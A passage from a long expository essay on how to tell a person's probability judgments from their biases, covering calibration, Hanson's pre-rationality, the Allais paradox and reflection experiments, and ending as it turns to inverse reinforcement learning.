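A forecaster who gives 0.5 to everything is coherent but uninformed, and a coherent person can also be confidently wrong. Consider a man who gives a probability of 0.90 to the claim that his city is hiding poison in the tap water. An independent laboratory is about to test it. He thinks a clean result has a probability of 0.95 if there is a cover-up, because the city would bribe the laboratory, and 0.90 if there is none, because laboratories sometimes raise false alarms. A clean result then raises his credence from 0.90 to

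(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.905.

He has applied Bayes' theorem correctly. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him, and a program that searches for the nearest coherent probabilities would return the ones he gave.

Asking the man how accurate he expects to be doesn't help either. As BSPS's *Accuracy and Calibration* notes, he must expect his own probability to do best under any proper scoring rule. With the squared penalty, he expects a penalty of 0.09 for himself and 0.73 for a neighbour who gives the cover-up a probability of 0.10, while the neighbour expects the reverse. A critic who wants to call the man's belief a bias must therefore appeal to something besides coherence, such as his record, how he formed the belief, or how he handles evidence.

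### The record of outcomes

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other number. To check this, an investigator groups her past forecasts by the number she stated and finds how often the events in each group happened. He can then recalibrate her forecasts by replacing each number she states with the frequency for that group.

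Probability judgments can be well calibrated and still biased. Suppose a doctor estimates a 20 percent chance of a heart attack for every patient with chest pain. If the true rate is 30 percent for men and 10 percent for women, and she sees equal numbers of each, her estimates are perfectly calibrated overall but too low for men and too high for women. An investigator could find this error by checking her estimates for men and women separately, but would have to think of dividing the patients by sex.

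In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Philip Dawid considers someone who forecasts every day and learns each result before the next forecast. Suppose a set of days is selected by any rule that uses only what she knows beforehand. Dawid proves that if she is coherent, she must be certain that her average forecast on those days and the share of events that happen will converge in the long run.

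For example, suppose she announces a median for each day's high temperature, a value she thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall below. By her own probabilities, the results are like tosses of a fair coin, so the chance that 80 or more of the first 100 highs exceed her medians is less than one in a billion. If that happens, an onlooker will conclude that she sets her medians too low. Yet she must still give the next high a probability of one half of exceeding her new median, because she has already taken the first hundred days into account in setting it.

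Dawid found this hard to accept, because no realistic forecaster is certain of her own calibration. He concluded that people should treat their probabilities as tentatively as they would a computer program for medical diagnosis, and change them when they fail, even though this is incoherent. Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that no finite run of days can contradict a claim about the long run, and that a complete set of probabilities would already contain a response to every possible run. These points defend the theorem, but Kadane also says nobody could write down such a set, so a real forecaster with a bad record has good reason to follow Dawid's advice.

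The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld criticised calibration further in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). Since every coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run, long-run calibration gives her no reason to prefer another coherent opinion to her own. In the short run, a forecaster who wants to look calibrated has a reason to hide what she knows. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday. If she says 0.5 for both days, there is an 82 percent chance that it will rain on exactly one of them, which would make her forecasts perfectly calibrated. If she reports her real beliefs, her forecasts cannot be perfectly calibrated, because each probability is used for only one day and the observed frequency of rain on that day must be 0 or 1.

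Seidenfeld also warned that a calibration record means little unless the investigator allows for connections between the questions. Someone might reasonably give each of twenty neighbouring farms a 10 percent chance of crop failure because there is a 10 percent chance of drought. If the drought comes and all twenty crops fail, the events she gave a 10 percent chance will have happened 100 percent of the time, and she will look badly calibrated even though her belief may have been entirely sound.

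### When recalibration breaks coherence

Suppose a forecaster thinks that exactly one of three companies will win a contract and gives each a probability of 1/3. Past events to which she gave 1/3 happened only a quarter of the time. An investigator who corrects each figure separately will give each company 1/4. These add up to only 3/4, so anyone who bets at those prices is open to a Dutch book. Rescaling the figures to add up to 1 returns them to 1/3, which undoes the correction.

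The past record must have come from a different kind of question, because when three companies each get 1/3 and one of them has to win, a third of the forecasts always come true. So that record gives no reason to think all three of these numbers are too high.

Choosing a different correction curve will not solve the problem. Let f(x) be the corrected version of a stated probability x. If two outcomes have probabilities x + y and 1 − x − y, the corrected figures must satisfy

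f(x + y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1.

If the forecaster divides the first outcome into two parts, with probabilities x and y, they must also satisfy

f(x) + f(y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1.

It follows that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The only curve that meets these conditions and stays between 0 and 1 is f(x) = x, which leaves her answers unchanged. An investigator can avoid the problem by treating all the answers together as evidence about who will win, as in the external approach of Lindley, Tversky and Brown. But he then needs to know how her errors on related questions are correlated, which a calibration curve does not show.

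### Bias, information and noise

A poor record doesn't by itself show what went wrong. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in someone's forecasts that correlates with what happens. Noise is the rest of the variation. They illustrate this with forecasters who predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The table below adds the average squared penalty to their example in its last column.

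| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | always 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks heads has a probability of 0.6 | 0 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sees one relevant and one unrelated toss and trusts both | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

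The biased forecaster does almost as well as the unbiased one who saw the same toss. The forecaster in the last row has information and no bias, but she does worse than someone who knows nothing. Her forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from information and 0.125 from noise.

For real events, Satopää and colleagues suppose that all the relevant facts add up to a hidden quantity Z*, and that the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster bases her prediction on Z₀, her own reading of Z*. Her bias is the difference between the averages of Z₀ and Z*. Her information is their covariance, a measure of how far they move together, and her noise is the variance of Z₀ minus that covariance. Satopää and colleagues have to assume that she doesn't know about her own bias and noise, because a forecaster with information γ and noise δ who allowed for the noise would give the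 same pattern of answers as a noiseless one with information γ²/(γ + δ). If γ and δ were both 0.4, for example, her answers would look like those of a noiseless forecaster with half her information.

The team applied the model to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The organisers had trained some forecasters in probabilistic reasoning, put some in teams and grouped the best performers together. Each measure worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was meant to remove biases. According to slides from INSEAD (2023), the business school where Satopää works, training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while the other two measures affected all three components. The blog Commoncog quotes an earlier version of the analysis, which found that only teamwork reduced bias. Satopää's rule of thumb at the time was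 that noise reduction accounted for about half of the total improvement.

Bias could still matter despite these results, because the model counts only average error as bias. Suppose a partisan overrates his own party's chances by the same amount on every question. If half the questions ask whether his party will win and half whether its rival will, his forecasts are too high on one half and too low on the other. His average error is zero, so the model counts this predictable bias as noise. Averaging many people's forecasts would not remove it if they all supported the same party. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out more information.

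All of these methods need many questions with known answers. Satopää and colleagues say that separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event may be impossible. A person's record also cannot test their beliefs about questions that are never settled. The man who is suspicious of his city may be well calibrated about football and the weather, but he will dispute any inquiry that claims to settle the question about the water.

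### Where the belief came from

A critic can also ask what caused the belief. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who is convinced that fleas sing and then learns that an experimenter adjusted his brain to give him odd beliefs. Staying convinced would seem irrational. Hanson turns this intuition into a condition on priors, which he calls pre-rationality.

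Suppose there were a gene for optimism and a gene for pessimism, and a brother and sister each had an even chance of inheriting either. He inherits optimism and gives a new business a 0.6 chance of surviving. She inherits pessimism and gives it 0.4 on the same evidence. Hanson imagines an earlier version of the brother who does not yet know which prior he will get. This earlier self has a "pre-prior", q, that covers both the business and the genes. Pre-rationality requires that

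q(event, given that he gets prior p) = p(event).

The brother must be able to treat his prior as something he learned. So q has to give the business a 0.6 chance if he inherits optimism and 0.4 if he inherits pessimism, which makes his genes evidence about the business. But the process that shuffles genes has nothing to do with businesses. If he accepts this, he cannot consistently keep a prior that depends on which gene he got.

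Hanson concludes more generally that when two people with the same data disagree because of their priors, such as two astronomers estimating the size of the universe, each must believe that his own prior tracks the truth in a way the other's does not. If they agree enough about where their priors came from, they must have the same prior. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit experiment have no such reason to favor their own high forecasts, since those forecasts came from a role assigned at random.

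Wei Dai, a computer engineer, worked through a simpler case in *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*. A programmer tosses one coin to decide whether an AI will assign a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 to heads on a second, unrelated toss. No pre-prior can satisfy Hanson's condition here, because the condition would require the first toss to be evidence about the second.

Dai mainly objects that the condition doesn't specify what the AI should do next. Hanson suggested in reply that the AI should change its prior to whatever the condition requires. But suppose the AI has the optimistic prior and calculates how likely heads is, given that it received that prior. It can use only its own probabilities, so the answer is 0.6 and nothing changes. The conflict arises only in the case that didn't happen, where the AI would have said 0.4, and it can decide that it would have been mistaken there.

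In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai suggests a solution to this example. The two possible AIs are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would too. This reasoning leads to 0.5 only because the case is symmetrical. A person who inherited a gloomy temperament would first have to decide which other temperaments she might have had and how likely each was.

The AI researcher Abram Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the AI, although it breaks no law of probability. But in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* he says he has no idea how the repair should work. He also asks why a condition on pre-priors should persuade anyone, since no actual person has one. He gives the example of a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers can make it repair itself when it finds evidence of a hit, if the damage is not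 too great, because the undamaged beliefs still describe what the damaged ones should be. Hanson answered that one paper can't be expected to provide a full method for becoming rational, and that theorists have to collect constraints slowly. That is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but correcting a plaintiff's forecast requires a specific number.

The condition also rules out some sensible beliefs. One example, from a comment on Dai's first post, is a lottery for AI construction kits. The winner, Riana, builds an AI that correctly gives each lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the superstitious Sally had won, her AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows this and regards the other AI as wrong, which seems right. Yet Hanson conceded in the discussion that someone who reasonably believes "if a crazy person had programmed me, I would have crazy beliefs"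 is not pre-rational by his definition.

A bias that everyone shares may still satisfy the condition, because Hanson allows a prior to depend on the average attitudes of the human species. If everyone overrates vivid dangers to the same degree, siblings won't disagree about them, so comparing siblings won't expose the bias.

### Debunking a belief

Philosophers use a related argument, called debunking, against moral beliefs. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates it with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Evolutionary debunkers similarly argue that if natural selection gave people their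 values because those values helped them reproduce, the values may have no connection with moral truth.

Under both pre-rationality and debunking, a belief is suspect if its cause is unrelated to the truth. Debunking doesn't require a pre-prior, but it also gives the believer less guidance. When she discovers the pill, she learns that she should stop relying on the belief, but not what probability to give it instead. She can go back to what she thought before the pill or look the trees up, but someone who doubts a belief she has held since infancy has no earlier opinion to go back to.

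Dale and Saad distinguish local arguments, which target a particular set of values, from global ones, which target all values in a domain. A local argument can leave other beliefs to make the correction with. The most ambitious global argument leaves none, and they think it may be more reasonable to reject it than to give up so much. They also note the objection that evolutionary debunking would overgeneralise to other beliefs. Natural selection also shaped how people judge distance, but an animal that misjudged the edge of a cliff would have left fewer descendants. So a debunker has to show that the cause of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true.

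A belief that someone first held for a bad reason can also gain good support later. Someone who first believed that smoking is harmful because a cult leader said so may since have read the medical evidence. If we judged her belief only by how she acquired it, we would wrongly reject it.

### How the belief responds to evidence

The man who suspects his city can coherently become slightly more confident when the laboratory finds nothing, though this looks like a clear sign of bias. Coherence requires his credence before the test to equal the average of his possible credences afterwards, weighted by how likely he thinks each result is. If a clean result raises his credence from 0.90 to 0.905, a finding of poison must lower it, in this case to 0.82. If he would also treat a finding of poison as proof of the cover-up, he is incoherent. He can avoid the contradiction by deciding that each result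 is as likely with a cover-up as without one, and then neither result will change his credence.

A belief can also become stuck because people perceive evidence through their expectations. Suppose a woman thinks a colleague dislikes her, and each friendly gesture from him should lower her log-odds for this belief by 1. She sees each gesture partly as it is and partly as she expects it to be, so its apparent strength is 0.7 × (−1) plus 0.3 times her current log-odds. She then adds this figure to her log-odds as if it were new evidence.

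| Friendly gestures so far | Correct updating | Expectation counted twice | The same, with a weaker starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.994 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

If her prior is above about 0.91, she reads every kindness as sarcasm and becomes more certain. If it is below that, the same process eventually changes her mind. Her error is using her prior twice, first to interpret the gesture and then again when she combines it with what she already believed.

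Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found a similar pattern in 1979. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not, and varied which method went with which finding. Both groups thought the study that supported their view was better done, and both said they had become more convinced of that view. A reader can reasonably suspect that a surprising study is flawed, but if the two studies seemed equally reliable beforehand, their opposite findings should cancel out. A coherent reader could conclude that the unwelcome study was probably the flawed one without becoming more confident in their view of deterrence. However, the participants reported their own changes of mind, and later experiments that measured opinions before and after have often found less polarisation.

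### When is a strong prior legitimate?

Some people are right to change their beliefs very little when they see new evidence. A physicist may give a perpetual motion machine one chance in a billion of being real. If a fraud or a mistake could produce an equally convincing demonstration one time in a hundred, seeing one raises her credence only to about one in ten million. A hundred more demonstrations by the same inventor would add little, because the same trick could explain all of them. If we considered only how little her belief changes, she would look as stubborn as the man with the tap water.

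People can even be right to read apparently contrary evidence as support for what they believe. Honest elections almost never give a ruler 99 percent of the vote, so an observer who already suspected fraud should become more suspicious after such a result, even though it might suggest that the ruler is popular.

Unlike a stubborn believer, the physicist has a prior that summarises many experiments that could have turned out differently. She can also say in advance what would change her mind, such as a machine that ran for a year in her own laboratory, monitored by her own instruments. Dawid discusses a minimal version of this requirement, which Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. It forbids giving a probability of 0 to anything that could really happen, because no evidence can revise a 0. Coherence alone doesn't require following the rule. In his comment on Dawid, Kadane describes a coherent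 person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and of no rain on every even-numbered day. A credence of one in a trillion obeys Cromwell's rule but is almost as hard to revise as 0.

An investigator can ask the man what result would lower his credence and write down the answer before the test. If he says that no laboratory could be trusted, they then have to argue about how often cities bribe laboratories rather than about his prior. There may be a record of such cases, but if there isn't, the investigator can call the man's 0.95 unreasonable only by relying on her own beliefs about cities.

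A belief can also be biased even if the person updates it correctly on new evidence. Suppose a plaintiff gives himself a 0.75 chance of winning, and a neutral stranger who has read the same file gives him 0.50. The judge then makes a ruling that is half as likely if the plaintiff will win as if he will lose. The plaintiff correctly drops to 0.60 and the stranger to 0.33. The plaintiff's odds are still three times the stranger's, as they were before the ruling, because correct updating preserves the original exaggeration.

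## Can people's own reflection decide what counts as an error?

A stranger who calls a plaintiff's forecast exaggerated is judging it by a standard the plaintiff may not accept. One way to avoid this is to let the plaintiff decide what counts as an error. A bias is then whatever a person would give up after seeing the conflict in his judgments and thinking it over, and whatever he would keep is his real opinion. In 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa similarly defined a way of behaving as rational for a particular person if she doesn't want to change it after someone has taken her through an analysis of it.

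Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on choices between gambles. These choices are relevant to credences because Savage derived personal probability from axioms about choice. Someone who rejects the axioms therefore also rejects his argument for having coherent credences.

### Savage changes his mind

In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices, each between two gambles. Savage later presented the four gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

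| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Allais had described the gambles only by their probabilities, with Gamble 3 as an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 as a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. A certain fortune seems too good to risk, but when the chance of winning is small either way, people tend to choose the bigger prize.

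These choices broke one of Savage's own axioms. Within each pair, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets should not affect the choice. Without them, the two choices are identical. Let u be the utility of each prize. After removing what the gambles in each pair share, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0),

and preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires exactly the opposite.

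Savage then looked at the tickets again and asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he decided he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all. He still felt drawn to his first answer, but he wrote of the change, "I have corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference looks trifling. The man then realises he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car.

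Savage could have satisfied the axiom just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct his reasoning and find that no step explains why his new preference was the correct one. Both descriptions of the gambles are accurate, but the one using probabilities draws attention to the difference between a 90 percent and an 89 percent chance of winning nothing, which looks unimportant, while the table of tickets draws attention to the difference between one losing ticket and none, which looks important. Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage found a legitimate way to make his own preferences consistent, but deny that his example shows how an outsider could tell which of someone's preferences is the mistake.

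Allais drew the opposite conclusion from the same choices. According to *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014), he treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could directly refute, while Savage saw the theory as a more general characterisation, and the two sides never reached agreement.

### Do other people change their minds?

Savage had an obvious reason to side with his own axiom. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who broke the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

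That sample was small and the money was imaginary. Economists in Osnabrück have since repeated the experiment with 147 people who could win real money. Before the arguments, 60 of them broke the axiom, and afterwards 61 did, but many people had switched. Of the 60 who first broke the axiom, 32 now obeyed it, while 33 of the 87 who first obeyed it now broke it, nearly all in the way Allais defended. By Gilboa's test, about half of those who first broke the axiom had made a mistake, but so had more than a third of those who first obeyed it.

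People may also accept an experimenter's argument just to be agreeable. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by confronting people with their own commitments. They explained six rules to 110 subjects, mostly students in Ohio, using coloured circles to represent unspecified lotteries. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. For each rule, subjects could either let the experimenters apply it on their behalf or make the choice themselves, and this decision could affect what they earned. About 85 percent let the rule be applied. All subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Finally, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop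 the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

To test whether people would accept any rule, the researchers also offered a reversed version of each one, such as a rule that gives C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10 percent of subjects accepted the reversed rules. The table shows how people handled each conflict.

| Rule in conflict with the choice | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
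|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All reversed rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The first row supports Savage, since subjects changed the choice almost four times as often as they dropped the rule, but the last two rows undermine this support. Independence requires someone who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The reversed rule requires the preference to flip, which makes little sense. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested both rules on 500 people online, and those who had accepted the reversed rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as those who had accepted independence. At least some of the revisions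 must therefore come from something other than seeing that the rule is right.

In the same online study, people who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 percent. People who scored above average changed their choices about as often as they dropped the rule. This is some evidence against the idea that better thinkers side with the rule, although Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that the pattern is hard to interpret.

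How researchers present a rule can also affect whether people endorse it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that placing sensible rules beside absurd ones had made the sensible ones look better. They left out the absurd rules and displayed the lotteries so that subjects could see what each would pay for the same random number. One pair looked like this:

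| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Suppose two lotteries each have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but the chance of winning €9 is 42 percent in the first and 38 percent in the second. The first is better by any ordinary standard. Someone might still choose the second to avoid ending up with nothing when the first would have paid €30. If people care about regret, they may be deliberately breaking the rule that favors the first lottery.

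Under the rule closest to the axiom Savage broke, changing a prize that both options share should not change which option a person prefers. In Ohio, 82 percent of subjects accepted this rule, but only 40 percent did in the new experiment. Herweg and colleagues also classified violations by what subjects did at the end. They called a violation a mistake if the subject endorsed the rule and corrected the choices, and intentional if the subject rejected the rule and kept breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations that clearly fit either description were intentional.

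That figure doesn't directly contradict the 47 percent from Ohio, because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only conflicts involving rules that subjects had already accepted. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the Ohio data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. People say they want to follow the standard rules, but the evidence that they regard breaking them as a mistake holds for only two of the six: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. The other four are harder to grasp, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, a person who leaves a choice unchanged may have understood the argument and rejected it, or may not have understood it.

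### Misapplying a rule and rejecting it

Kahneman and Tversky drew a similar distinction in 1982. A person makes an error of application if he accepts a rule but fails to follow it, and an error of comprehension if he doesn't recognise the rule as valid. Dietrich and colleagues give an arithmetic example of the first kind. Someone who adds 11,866 and 14,977 and gets 26,853 has misapplied rules he accepts, and he will change the answer to 26,843 as soon as he checks it. He can judge this error well by reflecting because he already accepted the rules.

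The conjunction fallacy is harder to classify. People accept the conjunction rule in general, which suggests that they err in applying it, but most students preferred the argument from resemblance in the Linda problem. Even people who follow the rule may still feel drawn to an answer they don't endorse, as Savage did. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer, but that a little figure in his head kept shouting that Linda couldn't just be a bank teller.

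Explanations may also fail to carry over to new problems. In an experiment from the 1970s, people who revised their probabilities too little in response to new evidence performed almost perfectly once the experimenters told them the correct answers. When the task changed, they went back to revising too little. They had accepted corrections to particular answers without learning the rule behind them.

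Sometimes even an expert rejects a correct explanation. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, because it wins whenever the first guess was wrong. The mathematician Paul Erdős refused to believe this when a friend explained it, and accepted it only after seeing a computer simulation. If the friend had stopped at the explanation, Erdős's wrong answer would have counted as his considered opinion under the reflection test, not as an error.

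### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoning

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments could never show people to be generally irrational. He relied on an account of justification that Nelson Goodman had proposed in the 1950s and that John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. On this account, people justify their rules of reasoning by comparing them with particular judgments. They change a rule if it leads to a judgment they can't accept, and they change a judgment if it conflicts with a rule they are unwilling to give up. They reach equilibrium when their rules and judgments no longer conflict.

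Cohen compared reasoning to grammar. Linguists work out the grammar of English from what its speakers find acceptable, so speakers often make slips, but they can't all have the wrong grammar. He argued that the rules of good reasoning likewise come from ordinary people's considered intuitions. Psychologists must rely on those same intuitions to describe people's underlying ability to reason, so that ability can't fall short of the rules. Cohen accepted that experiments can reveal slips, illusions and a lack of mathematical training, but he thought that in other cases the experimenters had applied the wrong standard.

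In one of Cohen's examples, a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is nineteen times as common. A test that is right 80 percent of the time for each disease reports that she has B. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that she has A is still 19/23, or about 0.83. Cohen nevertheless thought she should take the treatment for B, because she cares about her own case and not about how often the test succeeds across a population.

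Out of 100 such patients, 95 have A and 5 have B. The test result is B for 19 of those with A and 4 of those with B, so Cohen's advice gives the wrong treatment to 19 of the 23 patients who get that result. These figures apply to any one of those patients unless she knows something that sets her apart from the other 22. Cohen was a careful philosopher who had thought about the example at length, but a patient who followed his considered view would probably get the wrong treatment.

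Stephen Stich had already attacked this way of justifying rules in a 1980 paper with the psychologist Richard Nisbett. They argued that people can be in reflective equilibrium with bad rules. Many gamblers think that a number that hasn't come up for a long time is due, and some defend this as a general principle. Stich and Nisbett found the same idea in an 1874 logic textbook, which taught that if one face of a die doesn't appear in many throws, its chances keep growing until they are close to certainty. The textbook's author had presumably reflected on this bad rule and still accepted it.

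A defender of Cohen can reply that the gambler hasn't reflected enough, since he probably also believes that dice have no memory, which conflicts with his other belief. But he could resolve the conflict by deciding that dice do have a memory, or that luck balances out in some other way, and his rules and judgments would then be stable. Rawls's fuller version, wide reflective equilibrium, also requires people to consider rival theories and the arguments for them. This would help if the gambler found the better theory more convincing, but Erdős's reaction to the Monty Hall problem shows that even a great mathematician may not.

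Stich and Nisbett suggested that people should defer to the considered judgment of experts. This is often sensible advice, and it is how most people learn that the gambler is wrong. But it abandons the original proposal, because the standard no longer comes from the person's own reflection. Someone must also decide who the experts are, and a logician whose 1874 textbook endorsed the gambler's fallacy would have seemed a reasonable choice at the time.

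### Reflection under better conditions

If actual reflection is unreliable, one could ask instead what a person would conclude under ideal conditions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Coherent" here means that different people's extrapolated wishes agree, not that their credences fit a single probability distribution.

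In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and wants to help Fred should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. This is a very short extrapolation, and Fred would agree with it at once. Yudkowsky recognised that longer extrapolations could be harder to predict, contradict themselves, or reach conclusions that the person today would neither understand nor accept.

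The standard needs a change before it can apply to beliefs. A forecaster who knew everything would know whether it will rain tomorrow, so his credence would be 0 or 1 and wouldn't show what he should believe today. The ideal version of him must have the same evidence about the weather, but more time, more skill at reasoning and perhaps more knowledge of the mistakes people make. If the question is about a digit of pi, even extra time is too much, because the ideal version would calculate the digit. An investigator has to decide which kinds of ignorance to remove, and each choice gives a different "true" credence.

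Ideal reflection handles cases like Erdős's, since a better-informed Erdős would accept the right answer. But nobody can observe what a person would think under ideal conditions, so an investigator has to predict it. An investigator who is sure that good reasoning leads to Savage's axiom will predict that an ideally reflective Allais would have changed his mind.

### Three ways reflection can go wrong

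The order in which people consider things may determine which judgments they settle on. The forecaster who gave 0.4 to rain on day one, 0.8 to rain on day two if day one is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both days might first recall the records behind the first two figures, feel sure of them, and raise the third to 0.32. If he first recalled how seldom it rains two days running, he might keep the 0.2 and lower the 0.8 to 0.5. Either way, his figures would be coherent, he would be content with them, and further thought might never change them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers considered moral dilemmas about runaway trains influenced their verdicts, and even which general principles they went on to endorse. In a later study, asking philosophers to reflect carefully did not remove the effect.

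Persuasion is another difficulty, because the people in Osnabrück moved towards whichever side they read an argument for. In a related experiment, people switched about as often after reading both arguments as after reading only one, even though showing both seems fairer. A skilled speaker could probably sway people more than a short written argument. If whatever survives discussion counts as a person's real belief, then when a lawyer talks a client into overconfidence, we would have to say the client believed it all along.

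A bias may also influence the reflection meant to identify it. Suppose a case file contains six considerations for the plaintiff and six for the defendant, and each should shift the plaintiff's log-odds of winning by 0.5. The plaintiff thinks of two that help him for every one that hurts him, until he runs out of helpful ones.

| Considerations recalled | For the plaintiff | Against him | His chance of winning, as he sees it |
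|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |

Complete reflection would correct the plaintiff's forecast, but the forecast gets worse with each row until he runs out of helpful considerations, and only the last three rows bring it back down. A real plaintiff is likely to stop somewhere in the first three rows, more certain than when he began. If he also overrates each helpful consideration, at 0.6 instead of 0.5, even complete reflection leaves his forecast at 0.65.

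Telling someone about a bias may not help much. Emily Pronin and colleagues told people who had just rated themselves better than average that this tendency is common, then asked whether their ratings were accurate. Most said they were. This fits the lawsuit experiments, in which warning people helped much less than having them list the weaknesses of their own case.

An investigator can guard against some of these problems by having a person reflect more than once, in a different way each time. The forecaster could start from different records on different days, and the plaintiff could prepare the defendant's case before returning to his own. If the answers converge, they are less likely to depend on the order in which the person considered the evidence or on one persuasive argument. If they don't, the investigator has no single considered opinion to recover. But convergence can't reveal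 a bias that affects every attempt. Two lifelong supporters of the same football team could argue both sides of every match, agree on a figure, and still overrate their team's chances.

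## Does the same problem arise for what people want?

An investigator who can't separate a person's beliefs from his errors has the same problem with his goals, even though people act on their goals all day long. Economists have inferred preferences from choices for decades, and AI researchers now do the same so that a machine can learn what people want without a programmer having to specify it. Both groups have to decide which of a person's choices were mistakes, and they can't determine that from the choices alone.

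### Learning goals from behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, based on how much someone values it. Economists call a similar function a utility function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. That works for chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from behaviour. For example, a computer observes someone scrambling eggs and looks for a reward function that would make their actions sensible.

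Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists working on the same task arrived at nearly the same equations. A common assumption in both fields is that people choose better actions more often, according to

probability of action a ∝ exp[Q(a)/σ],

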